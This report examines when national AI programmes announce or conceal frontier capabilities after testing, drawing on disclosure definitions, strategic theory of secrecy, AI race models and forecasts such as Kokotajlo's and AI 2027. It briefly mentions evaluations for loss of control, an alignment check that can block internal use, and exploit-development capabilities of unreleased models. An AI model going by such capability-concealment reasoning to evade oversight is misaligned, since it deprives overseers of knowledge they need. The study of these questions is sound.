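# Whether national AI programmes announce or conceal frontier capabilities after internal testing

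## What counts as disclosing or withholding an AI capability

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what anyone has built. Its developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, so they test it. For weeks, months or longer, they may know that it can, say, break into well-defended computers while nobody outside knows. Governments care about that interval because some of these abilities bear on espionage, war and the economy. A national AI programme, meaning AI development that a state runs, funds for its own ends or directs, can announce a capability at once, wait until testing ends, or keep it secret for years. Which of these a programme has done depends a good deal on what counts as disclosure.

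### From training to release

Development starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a vast collection of text and other data. In post-training, developers use examples, ratings and graded tasks to make it follow instructions and refuse some requests. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, lists evaluations before deployment as the next stage, followed by monitoring after deployment. In practice the stages overlap, because developers also test copies of the model ("snapshots") saved during training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists tests during training, before deployment and after it.

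In a capability evaluation, testers give the model tasks and record how many it completes. Other testers look for prompts that get past the safeguards and make the model do what it should refuse. They may also test a version without safeguards to see the full extent of an ability.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic trained in early 2026, went through every stage from internal review to limited release. Anthropic reports in the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks) that the model showed signs of very strong general abilities early in training. Staff therefore held a 24-hour review, the company's first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. They opened an early version to internal use on 24 February. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for cyber and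 weapons risks, loss of control and manipulation. Anthropic's testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and the company then released it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. By September OpenAI had a comparable check. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

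News of a capability can stop at any handover along this path. For example, a result on a training snapshot can stay in the evaluation team's internal log until somebody senior decides that it matters. But a developer that doesn't know about a capability, because it tested poorly or not at all, is not withholding it. Anthropic admitted that late in its evaluations of Mythos Preview it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests missed and staff found only during limited internal use.

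Developers can also disclose or withhold a capability during internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern internal deployment, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that built it. The study argues that the most advanced systems will be used internally first, and that some may never be released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, which covers any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research or maintaining the training systems, even if outsiders can use the model too. The narrower definition is more useful for studying secrecy because it identifies the period when outsiders cannot discover the capability by using the model.

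Government testers may also learn of a capability and not disclose it. OpenAI lists two government testers as partners, CAISI in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute. Governments can also withhold the terms of testing. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose what its new voluntary framework for evaluating models contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

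Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that is never released does not prompt one. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview was the first it had published for a model it was not making generally available. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The same sources described a debate over keeping future frontier models internal. If the companies do so, the custom of reporting at release will no longer cover their strongest systems.

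### Existence, strength, method and access

A developer can disclose four things about a capability, and it can disclose any one of them without the others.

The most limited form of disclosure is saying only that a capability exists. In early December 2026 the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, said that discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption. A joint statement with other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The officials disclosed that the discoveries existed and roughly how serious the risk was, without saying what the discoveries were.

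Disclosing how strong a capability is requires details such as scores, success rates and comparisons with older models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber attack. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level. It reported that Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploit development and, in an expert-led trial, broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. Charnock and colleagues concede, about reports on internal models, that a developer could understate what its systems do if nobody else can examine them.

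Method means the data, algorithms and computing power the developer used to make the system. Developers say least about this. Anthropic describes the training data of Mythos Preview as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated, which gives a rival very little information.

Access means use of the system, and it comes in degrees. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, so ordinary customers got the model without the capability that had made it news. Publishing a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, gives the most access, because anyone with enough computing power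 can then run the model. The developer may still not disclose the data or the training recipe.

Whether a report counts as disclosure also depends on its audience. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a general summary and giving the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties in confidence. A confidential report may help a regulator a great deal, but it doesn't inform the public, so only a public statement counts as disclosure here. Leaks, such as those from unnamed employees in Mills's article, reveal some of what was secret without the developer deciding to disclose it. When the question is what a programme chooses to do, a leak is best treated as failed concealment.

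### The disclosure lag

The disclosure lag is the time from a developer's first internal evidence of a capability to the first public statement of it. An invented case shows how much the lag depends on what counts as evidence and what counts as a public statement.

A company under government direction is training a model called Kestrel. On 1 January a snapshot of the model finds a previously unknown flaw in a common operating system. Government testers confirm on 1 March that it can find such flaws. On 1 May the company announces that Kestrel has reached "a new level" in cyber security but gives no figures. On 1 July it publishes scores and lets forty partners use the model. Everyone else gets Kestrel on 1 November, with the cyber functions blocked. The company never explains how it trained the model.

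| What outsiders get | When | Time since first evidence | Position on 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 1 May | 4 months | Disclosed |
| Strength | 1 July | 6 months | Withheld |
| Access for partners | 1 July | 6 months | Withheld |
| Access for the public, cyber functions blocked | 1 November | 10 months | Withheld |
| Public access to the cyber functions | Never | No end | Withheld |
| Method | Never | No end | Withheld |

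The disclosure lag is four months. On 1 June, a minister could say that the company has been open about Kestrel, a critic could say that it is hiding Kestrel, and each could cite a row of the table. The starting date is also open to dispute. If the company calls the January result a fluke and counts from the confirmation in March, the lag drops to two months, even though nobody has acted differently. Published figures for real models need the same care. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release, but that is the lag to access, and the lag to a first public statement may be shorter.

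### Kinds of national programme

In a state-run laboratory, the government employs the researchers and owns the model, so one chain of command decides both what to test and what to disclose. At the frontier, such laboratories are mostly hypothetical. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines a US version, in which the federal government brings the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas) into a single project under its direct control. She notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called in 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

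A state-funded public model is one that a government pays a university, institute or company to build for general use, perhaps to serve a national language or reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Publicity is part of its purpose. A military or intelligence system is one that an armed service or agency builds or commissions for its own operations, or adapts from a commercial model to run on closed networks. The service or agency normally says nothing about it in public. Many such systems are clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their value once an adversary knows of them.

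The remaining kind is the private company under state direction, which keeps its owners and staff while the government steers its work through contracts, shareholdings or orders. The US Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that, read literally, the act could let the government take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, without nationalising any company, though she adds that lawyers and officials might well contest this.

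Most frontier models today come from companies, some under a degree of state direction and others with looser ties to a state. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025 that development was mainly in the private sector, with very little government oversight. Deciding which companies count as state-directed takes judgement. The Straits Times reports in *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* that four founders of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, worked between 2018 and 2021 on a project partly funded by an institute that British intelligence accuses of very strong ties to China's main spy agency. China's embassy in London called the allegations against the institute baseless. Even if they are true, past research funding does not show that Beijing decides what Z.ai announces today.

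The conduct of OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore evidence about national programmes partly by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because a company that announces a strong model may win customers and investors, and an intelligence agency has neither.

### Three predictions

Some people predict prompt announcement, meaning that a programme will tell the public within days or weeks of its first solid result. They think prestige, investment or the wish to impress rivals will outweigh the advantages of silence.

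The prediction of delay through testing is that the programme says nothing about the capability for some months while it measures it and builds safeguards. The programme then announces the capability, usually when testing ends or release is near.

If the programme sees the capability as an asset that publicity would spoil, it will plan no announcement, and we should expect it to keep the capability secret for years. The news will get out, if at all, through a leak, a rival's discovery, visible use or the opening of an archive.

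For the first few months, outsiders cannot distinguish a programme that is still testing a capability from one that is hiding it. The difference is whether finishing the tests would end the silence, so a programme can drift from testing into hiding if its tests never finish. A programme can also announce that a capability exists while concealing how strong it is. Such selective disclosure would count as prompt announcement by one measure and as secrecy by another.

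### The selection problem

Researchers can't count capabilities that are still secret, so the known cases understate how often states conceal capabilities and for how long. Historians are drawn to the more dramatic of the known cases, which biases the record in the opposite direction.

Suppose that national programmes discover 100 important capabilities in the same year. They announce 40 after a month and another 30 after six months of testing, and they try to keep the last 30 secret. Six of those 30 become public after ten years, and the other 24 are still secret after twenty. Suppose also that historians cover every secret that has become public but only one in ten of the ordinary announcements.

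| Course taken | All cases | Known after 20 years | In the history books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt announcement | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Delay through testing | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Secrecy for years | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 13 |
| Share kept secret for years | 30% | 8% | 46% |

Someone who counts every known case will conclude that long secrecy is rare, at 8 per cent, while someone who reads the histories will conclude that it is close to the norm. The true figure is 30 per cent, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out in practice. Known cases also understate how long secrecy lasts. The average lag among the 76 known cases is about 12 months, but including the 24 cases still secret after 20 years raises the average for all 100 to at least 67 months, and it is still rising.

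The record for AI is also very short. As of December 2026, the longest observable lag for a capability first found in 2023 is under four years. If a programme intends to conceal a capability for ten years, it cannot yet appear in the data as a ten-year case. Statisticians can record an unfinished case as "at least this long", but only if they know it exists.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* has the same problem, and acknowledges that its evidence on internal use is limited because companies do not make their practices public. Letting outsiders examine models before anything is public would partly remedy this. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026 METR examined the strongest in-house models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google and published a risk report covering them all. Enough of these examinations would yield a sample that does not depend on what the companies later choose to announce.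 For military and intelligence systems, the nearest equivalent is the declassified archive, which is released decades later and omits whatever the agency still wants to keep secret.

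## Strategic theory of when a state reveals or conceals a capability

Because the known cases are unrepresentative, some scholars use formal models to work out from a state's incentives when it should reveal a capability. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, is one example. Most of this theory is about weapons. It shows what would benefit a state under stated assumptions, and governments may act differently.

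### The basic trade-off

A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy or impress an ally, because neither knows that it exists. But a rival that learns of the weapon can look for a defence or build its own. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains why publicity hurts some weapons far more than others. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, whereas a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics stops working when the enemy repairs the flaw.

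A state could announce a capability without proving it, but a rival would probably take the announcement for a bluff. A demonstration would be more convincing but would also give the rival's engineers something to study. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, described the Pentagon's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." That leaves open which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

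Secrecy also causes problems inside a government. Green and Long report that even in classified war games many players have no clearance for the most secret programmes. One US war-gamer called these capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players had to trust that they existed and would work. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon may perform badly in action if its operators have never practised with it under realistic conditions.

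### Green and Long's two conditions

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2019) start from the premise that power affects relations between states only to the extent that others perceive it. Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Holmes explains that those scholars were thinking mainly of crises and wars, when an alert enemy can quickly exploit a disclosure on the battlefield. Green and Long instead consider decades of peacetime rivalry, when a state is trying to influence allies, neutrals, voters and hostile leaders, and may never fight the battle for which it is saving the secret. The political gain from disclosure can then exceed the military loss.

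In their account, whether a state gains more than it loses by revealing a capability depends on whether it could replace the capability if disclosure ruined it, and on whether and how soon the adversary could produce a countermeasure. They expect a state to reveal a capability when it has or could build a substitute and the adversary looks slow to respond, and to conceal one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter.

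Green and Long's 2017 essay gives one example of concealment and one of disclosure, each at an extreme of the theory. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed Canopy Wing, an electronic warfare programme to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. It had no obvious substitute and the Soviets could probably fix the weaknesses it exploited, so Washington kept it secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air defence radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures. Both examples fit the theory well, but the evidence about motives is thin. The Canopy Wing account relies on East German files,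 and Green and Long say only that their conditions "may have been why" Washington released the intercepts.

Submarines are a better test, because the technology changed repeatedly while the two rivals stayed the same. During the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, but American leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their boats quieter. A spy ring then told the Soviets, who responded as American leaders had feared, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. The 2019 article follows the contest through the rest of the Cold War. Holmes notes that early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast, while longer-range missiles later let them stay in defended waters near home. With each change both governments had to reconsider what to hide. Still,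 this is one rivalry, and a state facing several competitors would have to guess how each would respond.

Holmes objects to treating the choice as all or nothing. A navy can reveal that it can hit ships at a certain range while hiding the technical data about the missile and its sensors. According to Green and Long, the United States let Moscow learn in the 1980s that American stealth aircraft worked, but fed it false details about how they worked. This report calls such choices "selective disclosure", the term Thomas Mahnken uses in *Selective Disclosure*.

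### Copying, demonstrations and crises

Copying a capability gives a rival the same weapon, which goes further than cancelling the advantage with a countermeasure. Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, responded to Green and Long on this risk of technological diffusion. A capability can be safe from countermeasures and still easy to copy. Under the two conditions above, a state should reveal a capability if it is replaceable and the adversary is slow to respond. But if the disclosure also shows other states that the capability is possible, some of them may build it, including states that were never the intended audience. Green and Long's framework can partly account for this by counting imitation as another way for an adversary to respond. It has more trouble with third parties, since its second condition concerns only the adversary.

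Montgomery (2019) argues in *Signals of strength* that a state may have to demonstrate a military capability to deter an enemy or reassure an ally, because military strength is hard to judge from outside. Scholars have usually assumed, he writes, that states play down their capabilities, or show them off only for prestige or to signal resolve. On his view, a government may have to disclose more than it would like, because a claim alone would not convince its audience that the capability is real.

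Jensen and colleagues ask when a state would reveal a secret capability during a crisis, when the older literature saw the strongest case for concealment. They find three situations in which it might. A state may reveal the capability as a substitute for military action, hoping that showing the weapon will achieve what using it would. In a contest of brinkmanship, revealing the capability can lower the risk of inadvertent war. A state that is weak on the battlefield may also reveal a capability to compensate. In all three situations, the state must have kept the capability secret until the crisis.

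### When to use something that use will expose

*The Rational Timing of Surprise*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979), models mathematically how long a state should hold a secret capability in reserve. Using a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon to surprise an enemy risks revealing it, so the state must decide whether the current event is important enough to justify that risk.

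Axelrod illustrates the choice with a dice game in which the player can take the current roll or pay to roll again. His figures fit a prize of $3 per point and a charge of $3.50 per roll. On average, a player who accepts any roll makes $7, one who holds out for a three or better makes $8.25, and one who insists on a six loses $3. The best policy is therefore to set a threshold and accept any roll that meets it. Axelrod proves that a threshold policy is also best in the kind of model he uses.

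Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt the model to cyber operations. A state holds a "resource", meaning a way into a particular target's computers. It knows the stakes *s*, which are what it would gain by using the resource this year. It doesn't know future stakes, only how likely each level is. Four more quantities complete the model:

- Stealth, *S*, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the state uses it now.
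- Persistence, *P*, is the probability that it will still work next year if the state holds it back.
- The discount factor, *w*, is the present worth of one unit of gain a year from now. Axelrod and Iliev suggest about 0.9.
- The threshold, *T*, is the lowest level of stakes at which the state will act.

Write *q* for the probability that the stakes reach *T* in a given year, and *G* for the average gain when they do. With probability *q* the state acts, gains *G* and keeps a resource worth *wSV*. Otherwise it waits and keeps one worth *wPV*. Solving for *V*, the total expected value of the resource, gives

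V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

The following example uses the paper's formula unchanged but does not appear in the paper. Suppose a fair die sets the stakes each year, with *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.2, so the resource will probably not survive a single use. If the state waits for a 4 or more, *q* is one half and *G* is 5. With *P* = 0.9, the value is 2.5 divided by 0.505, or about 4.95. The table gives the values at every threshold for this resource and for a less persistent one.

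| Act when stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 4.66 | 4.14 |
| 3 | 4.92 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 4.95 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 2.41 |
| 6 | 3.39 | 1.34 |

The holder of the persistent resource does best to wait for a 4, while the holder of the perishable one does best to act at once, whatever the stakes. The top row is the same in both columns because persistence makes no difference to a state that never waits. Above a persistence of about 0.46, the holder does better to pass up a roll of 1 than to act at once.

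Stealth has the opposite effect to persistence, because a state that can use a resource repeatedly has little reason to ration it. A state has more reason to wait when very large stakes are possible but rare. For example, if the faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder of the persistent resource should wait for a 16.

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four episodes, one of which involved no software. In 2010 China controlled 97 per cent of world exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need, and buyers had not taken their dependence seriously. During a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained, China halted exports, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. China's hold on the market had high persistence and very low stealth, so under the model Beijing should have saved it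 for something more important. The Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges fits the model better, because the worm relied on several unknown software flaws that might soon have been repaired, and the attackers used it early. But Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth and persistence after the fact and without exact figures, so the episodes illustrate the model more than they test it.

### Disclosure in place of use

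Announcing a capability also gives up a secret, so the model applies here with some changes. *S* becomes the chance that the capability is still effective a year after the announcement. *P* is the chance that it stays both secret and effective if the state doesn't announce it. A leak or a rival's discovery of the same capability lowers *P*.

A cyber attack yields a gain once per use, but a disclosed capability can keep deterring for as long as others believe it works. If it brings a benefit *d* each year, its total value is d/(1 − wS), which is 1.2 times *d* when *S* is 0.2 and 5.3 times *d* when *S* is 0.9. A state that reveals that a capability exists but protects the method may keep *S* high, and so gain several times as much from the same announcement.

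Prestige can also depend on being first. If a state plans to announce a capability in June and a rival announces the same one in March, the state loses the prestige even though its own system works as well as before. Persistence can therefore be low for prestige and high for espionage, so a science ministry and an intelligence agency could run the same calculation on the same system and reach different conclusions.

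Axelrod assumes that the stakes do not depend on what the state does. This assumption is less plausible for disclosure than for use, because an announcement can start an arms race or calm a crisis and so change the value of later announcements. In a footnote to the 1979 paper, he credits William Harris with the point that peacetime can favour using a secret early. If a secret risks exposure every year and important events are rare, its owner may do better to use it now to influence the other side's defence spending. Forty years later, Green and Long centred their own argument for disclosure on long peacetime competition.

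### Racing with and without sight of rivals

Disclosure also lets rivals see how far ahead or behind they are, which may change how carefully they work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's system succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

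Armstrong and colleagues then compare races in which no team knows any capabilities, each team knows only its own, and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when two teams compete.

| Setting | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak. When everybody's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which can easily happen even when both are strong. With high enmity, making capabilities public therefore adds to the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information".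 They note an exception where enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, as in the bottom row.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this structure for two states but drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. Research involves luck. In their model state *i*, with a score of *k*ᵢ, beats state *j* with probability

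Pr(i wins) = exp(mkᵢ) / [exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)]

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that gives up a tenth of its safety to gain a lead of 0.1 over an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 52 per cent if *m* is 1. If *m* is 6 the chance rises to 65 per cent, and if *m* is 60 the state is almost sure to win. Cutting corners is tempting only when it buys a good deal of extra chance, so more decisive races are generally more dangerous.

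In this version, publicity leads states that discover they are far apart in capability to compete less, and states that discover they are close to drop their precautions. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. They reproduce the result of Armstrong and colleagues as the limiting case where *m* is infinite, but reject it as a general rule. The practical dispute is therefore about how predictable AI research is. Publicity makes the race more dangerous if a lead in computing power and staff reliably produces the better system, and safer if breakthroughs are largely luck.

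Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production but showed little evidence. American planners believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and prompted no race among its rivals. These examples show little more than that the mechanism is possible, because there is roughly one for each combination of secrecy and distance.

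*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds without knowing when the race would end. Those who fell behind became less careful, whereas in the theory a state that knows it is hopelessly behind should take fewer risks. If real governments behave like the players, announcing a large lead may be more dangerous than Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest.

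Both race models take what everyone knows as given and treat the race as a single contest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that unfolds over time, in which rivals see each other's progress only after a delay. Two firms choose every day how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a steady rate below the firms' full speed. If capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can tacitly agree to keep pace with safety, each knowing that the other will race if it sees cheating. But each firm sees its rival's system only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. If the safe pace is half of full speed and the lag is six months, a firm that cheats can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

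Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint fails at any lag when the danger is low, and can survive at any lag when the danger is high enough. In between, restraint survives only if the lag is below a certain limit. They model firms but think the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### Predictions for a quickly copied technology

Suppose that an AI system is useful for many purposes and that others can match it within months. If rivals have a 60 per cent chance of doing so within a year, persistence is at most 0.4, which is below the break-even point in the example above. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, the state should then use the capability quickly. It could do so without announcing anything, for example by spending those few months breaking into foreign networks. Saving the capability for a crisis, as Jensen and colleagues' scenarios require, makes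 sense only if the crisis comes soon.

Green and Long's conditions can favour concealing one part of a system and disclosing another. A rival can repair a software flaw in days, so a state should hide the particular flaws its model has found. The general ability to find flaws is a candidate for disclosure because it is much harder to counter and, if several models have it, none is irreplaceable. Montgomery's argument also supports disclosing it, since outsiders can't judge a model's strength by looking at a data centre. A test score or a supervised trial can convince them without revealing how the developers trained the model.

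The diffusion objection is strongest here, because a competent rival may need little more than the news that something is possible. How much this matters depends on how much sooner the news would let rivals catch up. If they would reach the same result in eight months unaided and in five after an announcement, silence gives the leader three extra months. That could decide a short conflict, but it is hardly a reason to keep a secret for years.

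Fast copying also keeps competitors close together, and publicity is most dangerous in a decisive race when competitors are close. A government that cares about accidents therefore has a reason to stay silent about a narrow lead, even if it has no wish to exploit it. Fudenberg and Koh's result gives a government that wants mutual restraint a reason to disclose instead, because its rivals will hold back only if they can find out soon enough that it is holding back too.

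## What writers on AI expect governments to do

Based on theory alone, a government has several reasons to keep quiet about a new AI system for months, but few to do so for years. The best-known forecast of AI secrecy also has it lasting months, and its author thinks even that would be disastrous.

### Kokotajlo's forecast of secrecy

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo sees a good chance that someone will train AGI this decade, meaning a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced to the public, but he lists no cases to support that figure. He also kept the essay in draft for a year, so it may describe the companies of 2024 better than those of 2026.

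Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep the system secret for longer while they use it to automate their own research and build stronger systems. He thinks they will fear a public backlash and competitors racing harder to catch up, and may privately worry that somebody will shut them down. Secrecy should be easier than it was for earlier projects, because companies are dividing their staff into silos and an AGI can do work that once needed many people, any of whom might talk. But he expects developers to struggle to hide AGI if they can only train it by having it learn from millions of customers.

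He still expects the White House to know, even if the project's leaders care only about their own power. If they don't tell the president, a whistleblower could alarm him and he might close the project. If they have already told him and asked him to help keep the technology out of Chinese hands, he will regard the same whistleblower as a traitor. The president can also help them tighten security and discredit leakers, and probably no other part of the government could stop the project without him. But he can't judge for himself whether the system is safe, and each outside expert he consults is another possible leak. In this account, a few dozen people would work on whether the system can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would make the decisions.

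Kokotajlo used to think that openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race, in line with the race models of Armstrong and colleagues. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that the Chinese Communist Party will find out through spying even if the American public does not. He also used to treat openness as a choice between publishing weights and staying silent. He had hoped that well-meaning developers would win, but now expects that even they would be tempted to abuse so much power. He says he is not confident in any of this.

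He proposes that AI companies disclose their models' capabilities while keeping the weights protected. Once a company reaches a set score on certain benchmarks, it would publish its best internal results on every capability measure of interest. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to all the models it still uses internally, and publish a "safety case" explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public. Employees could criticise the safety case openly.

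*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues, applies the forecast to an invented company called OpenBrain. The company judges its model Agent-2 too dangerous to release and puts it to work on AI research. The only people who know everything it can do are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. Its successor, Agent-3, also stays in-house, so the safety team spends less effort on preventing misuse by customers. In the summer of 2027 OpenBrain announces that it has reached AGI with a smaller model, Agent-3-mini. By the autumn it has the far stronger Agent-4, and an international scandal breaks out when the public learns what is going on. The AGI announcement therefore comes in the middle of a secret programme and leaves most of what OpenBrain is hiding undisclosed.

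Some readers doubt that the secret would amount to much, because progress is regular enough for anyone to guess that a developer nine months ahead has achieved longer tasks, better memory and fewer errors. The reply is that investors and people in the industry may well know, but everyone else can dismiss their talk as hype until a credible source confirms it. The evidence since the essay appeared is mixed. OpenAI warned the public about Astra before releasing it, which a company governed by fear of a backlash would be unlikely to do. But the unreleased models in Mills's article fit the forecast.

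Another objection to the proposals is that published results could show domestic competitors which research directions work and help them raise money, since American companies probably don't spy on each other as thoroughly as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Defenders accept that this would happen, but they think it matters more whether a closer race between American companies would reduce what they all spend on safety, and they doubt that it would.

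### Fear of theft and fear of attack

Other writers expect secrecy because they expect the state to take over AGI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028, as *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* recounts. He imagines a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site, and thinks the secrets of AGI will deserve the same protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber. But the US Air Force unveiled the B-21 in 2022 while keeping its designs secret, so a government could give AGI the same protection and still announce that it had it.

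Harris and Harris (2025) make the fullest case for a guarded project in *America's Superintelligence Project*, for which they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and laboratory staff. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. They fear that once an American company comes close to superintelligence, China will copy what it needs, sabotage the original and have its own companies finish the work. They therefore want new data centres with security built in from the start and close ties to counterintelligence. Most of their evidence comes from unnamed interviewees and is hard to check.

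Harris and Harris's diagnosis also supports the case against secrecy. They write that Beijing may at any given time know more about OpenAI's advances than Washington does. If so, a company that stays silent is hiding its work mainly from its own government and public. Harris and Harris would answer that this is why the United States needs better-protected facilities. But they also say that essential infrastructure takes years to build, so new facilities would not protect a capability that a laboratory finds before they are finished.

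A government may also stay silent for fear of being attacked. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers whether a state would start a preventive war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. There are reasons to doubt it, since cyberattacks might not work and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Still, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and the paper argues that a state might do so again, especially if its rival's systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly. A government with such systems would therefore have a strong motive to hide their progress.

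A rival that suspects an AI programme it cannot see may assume the worst. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure others, for example by publishing the specification of how its models should behave and writing down rules for how officials may use them. Breaking a public rule would damage the government's reputation and cause some practical friction. The paper rates that friction as minor, so it might not do much to reassure a frightened rival.

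The US government could also impose secrecy on private researchers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, in which agencies could classify kinds of AI research and anyone who published it would face the same consequences as for publishing other classified information. The scheme would have to survive constitutional challenge. It would also apply more naturally to research findings about methods than to the fact that a model has a particular capability.

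### Apollo and the case for announcement

The Apollo programme is the usual counter-example to the Manhattan Project. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, compares the two. Both cost about 0.4 per cent of American output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a classified military effort to build one weapon, while Apollo was a public civilian programme with many by-products.

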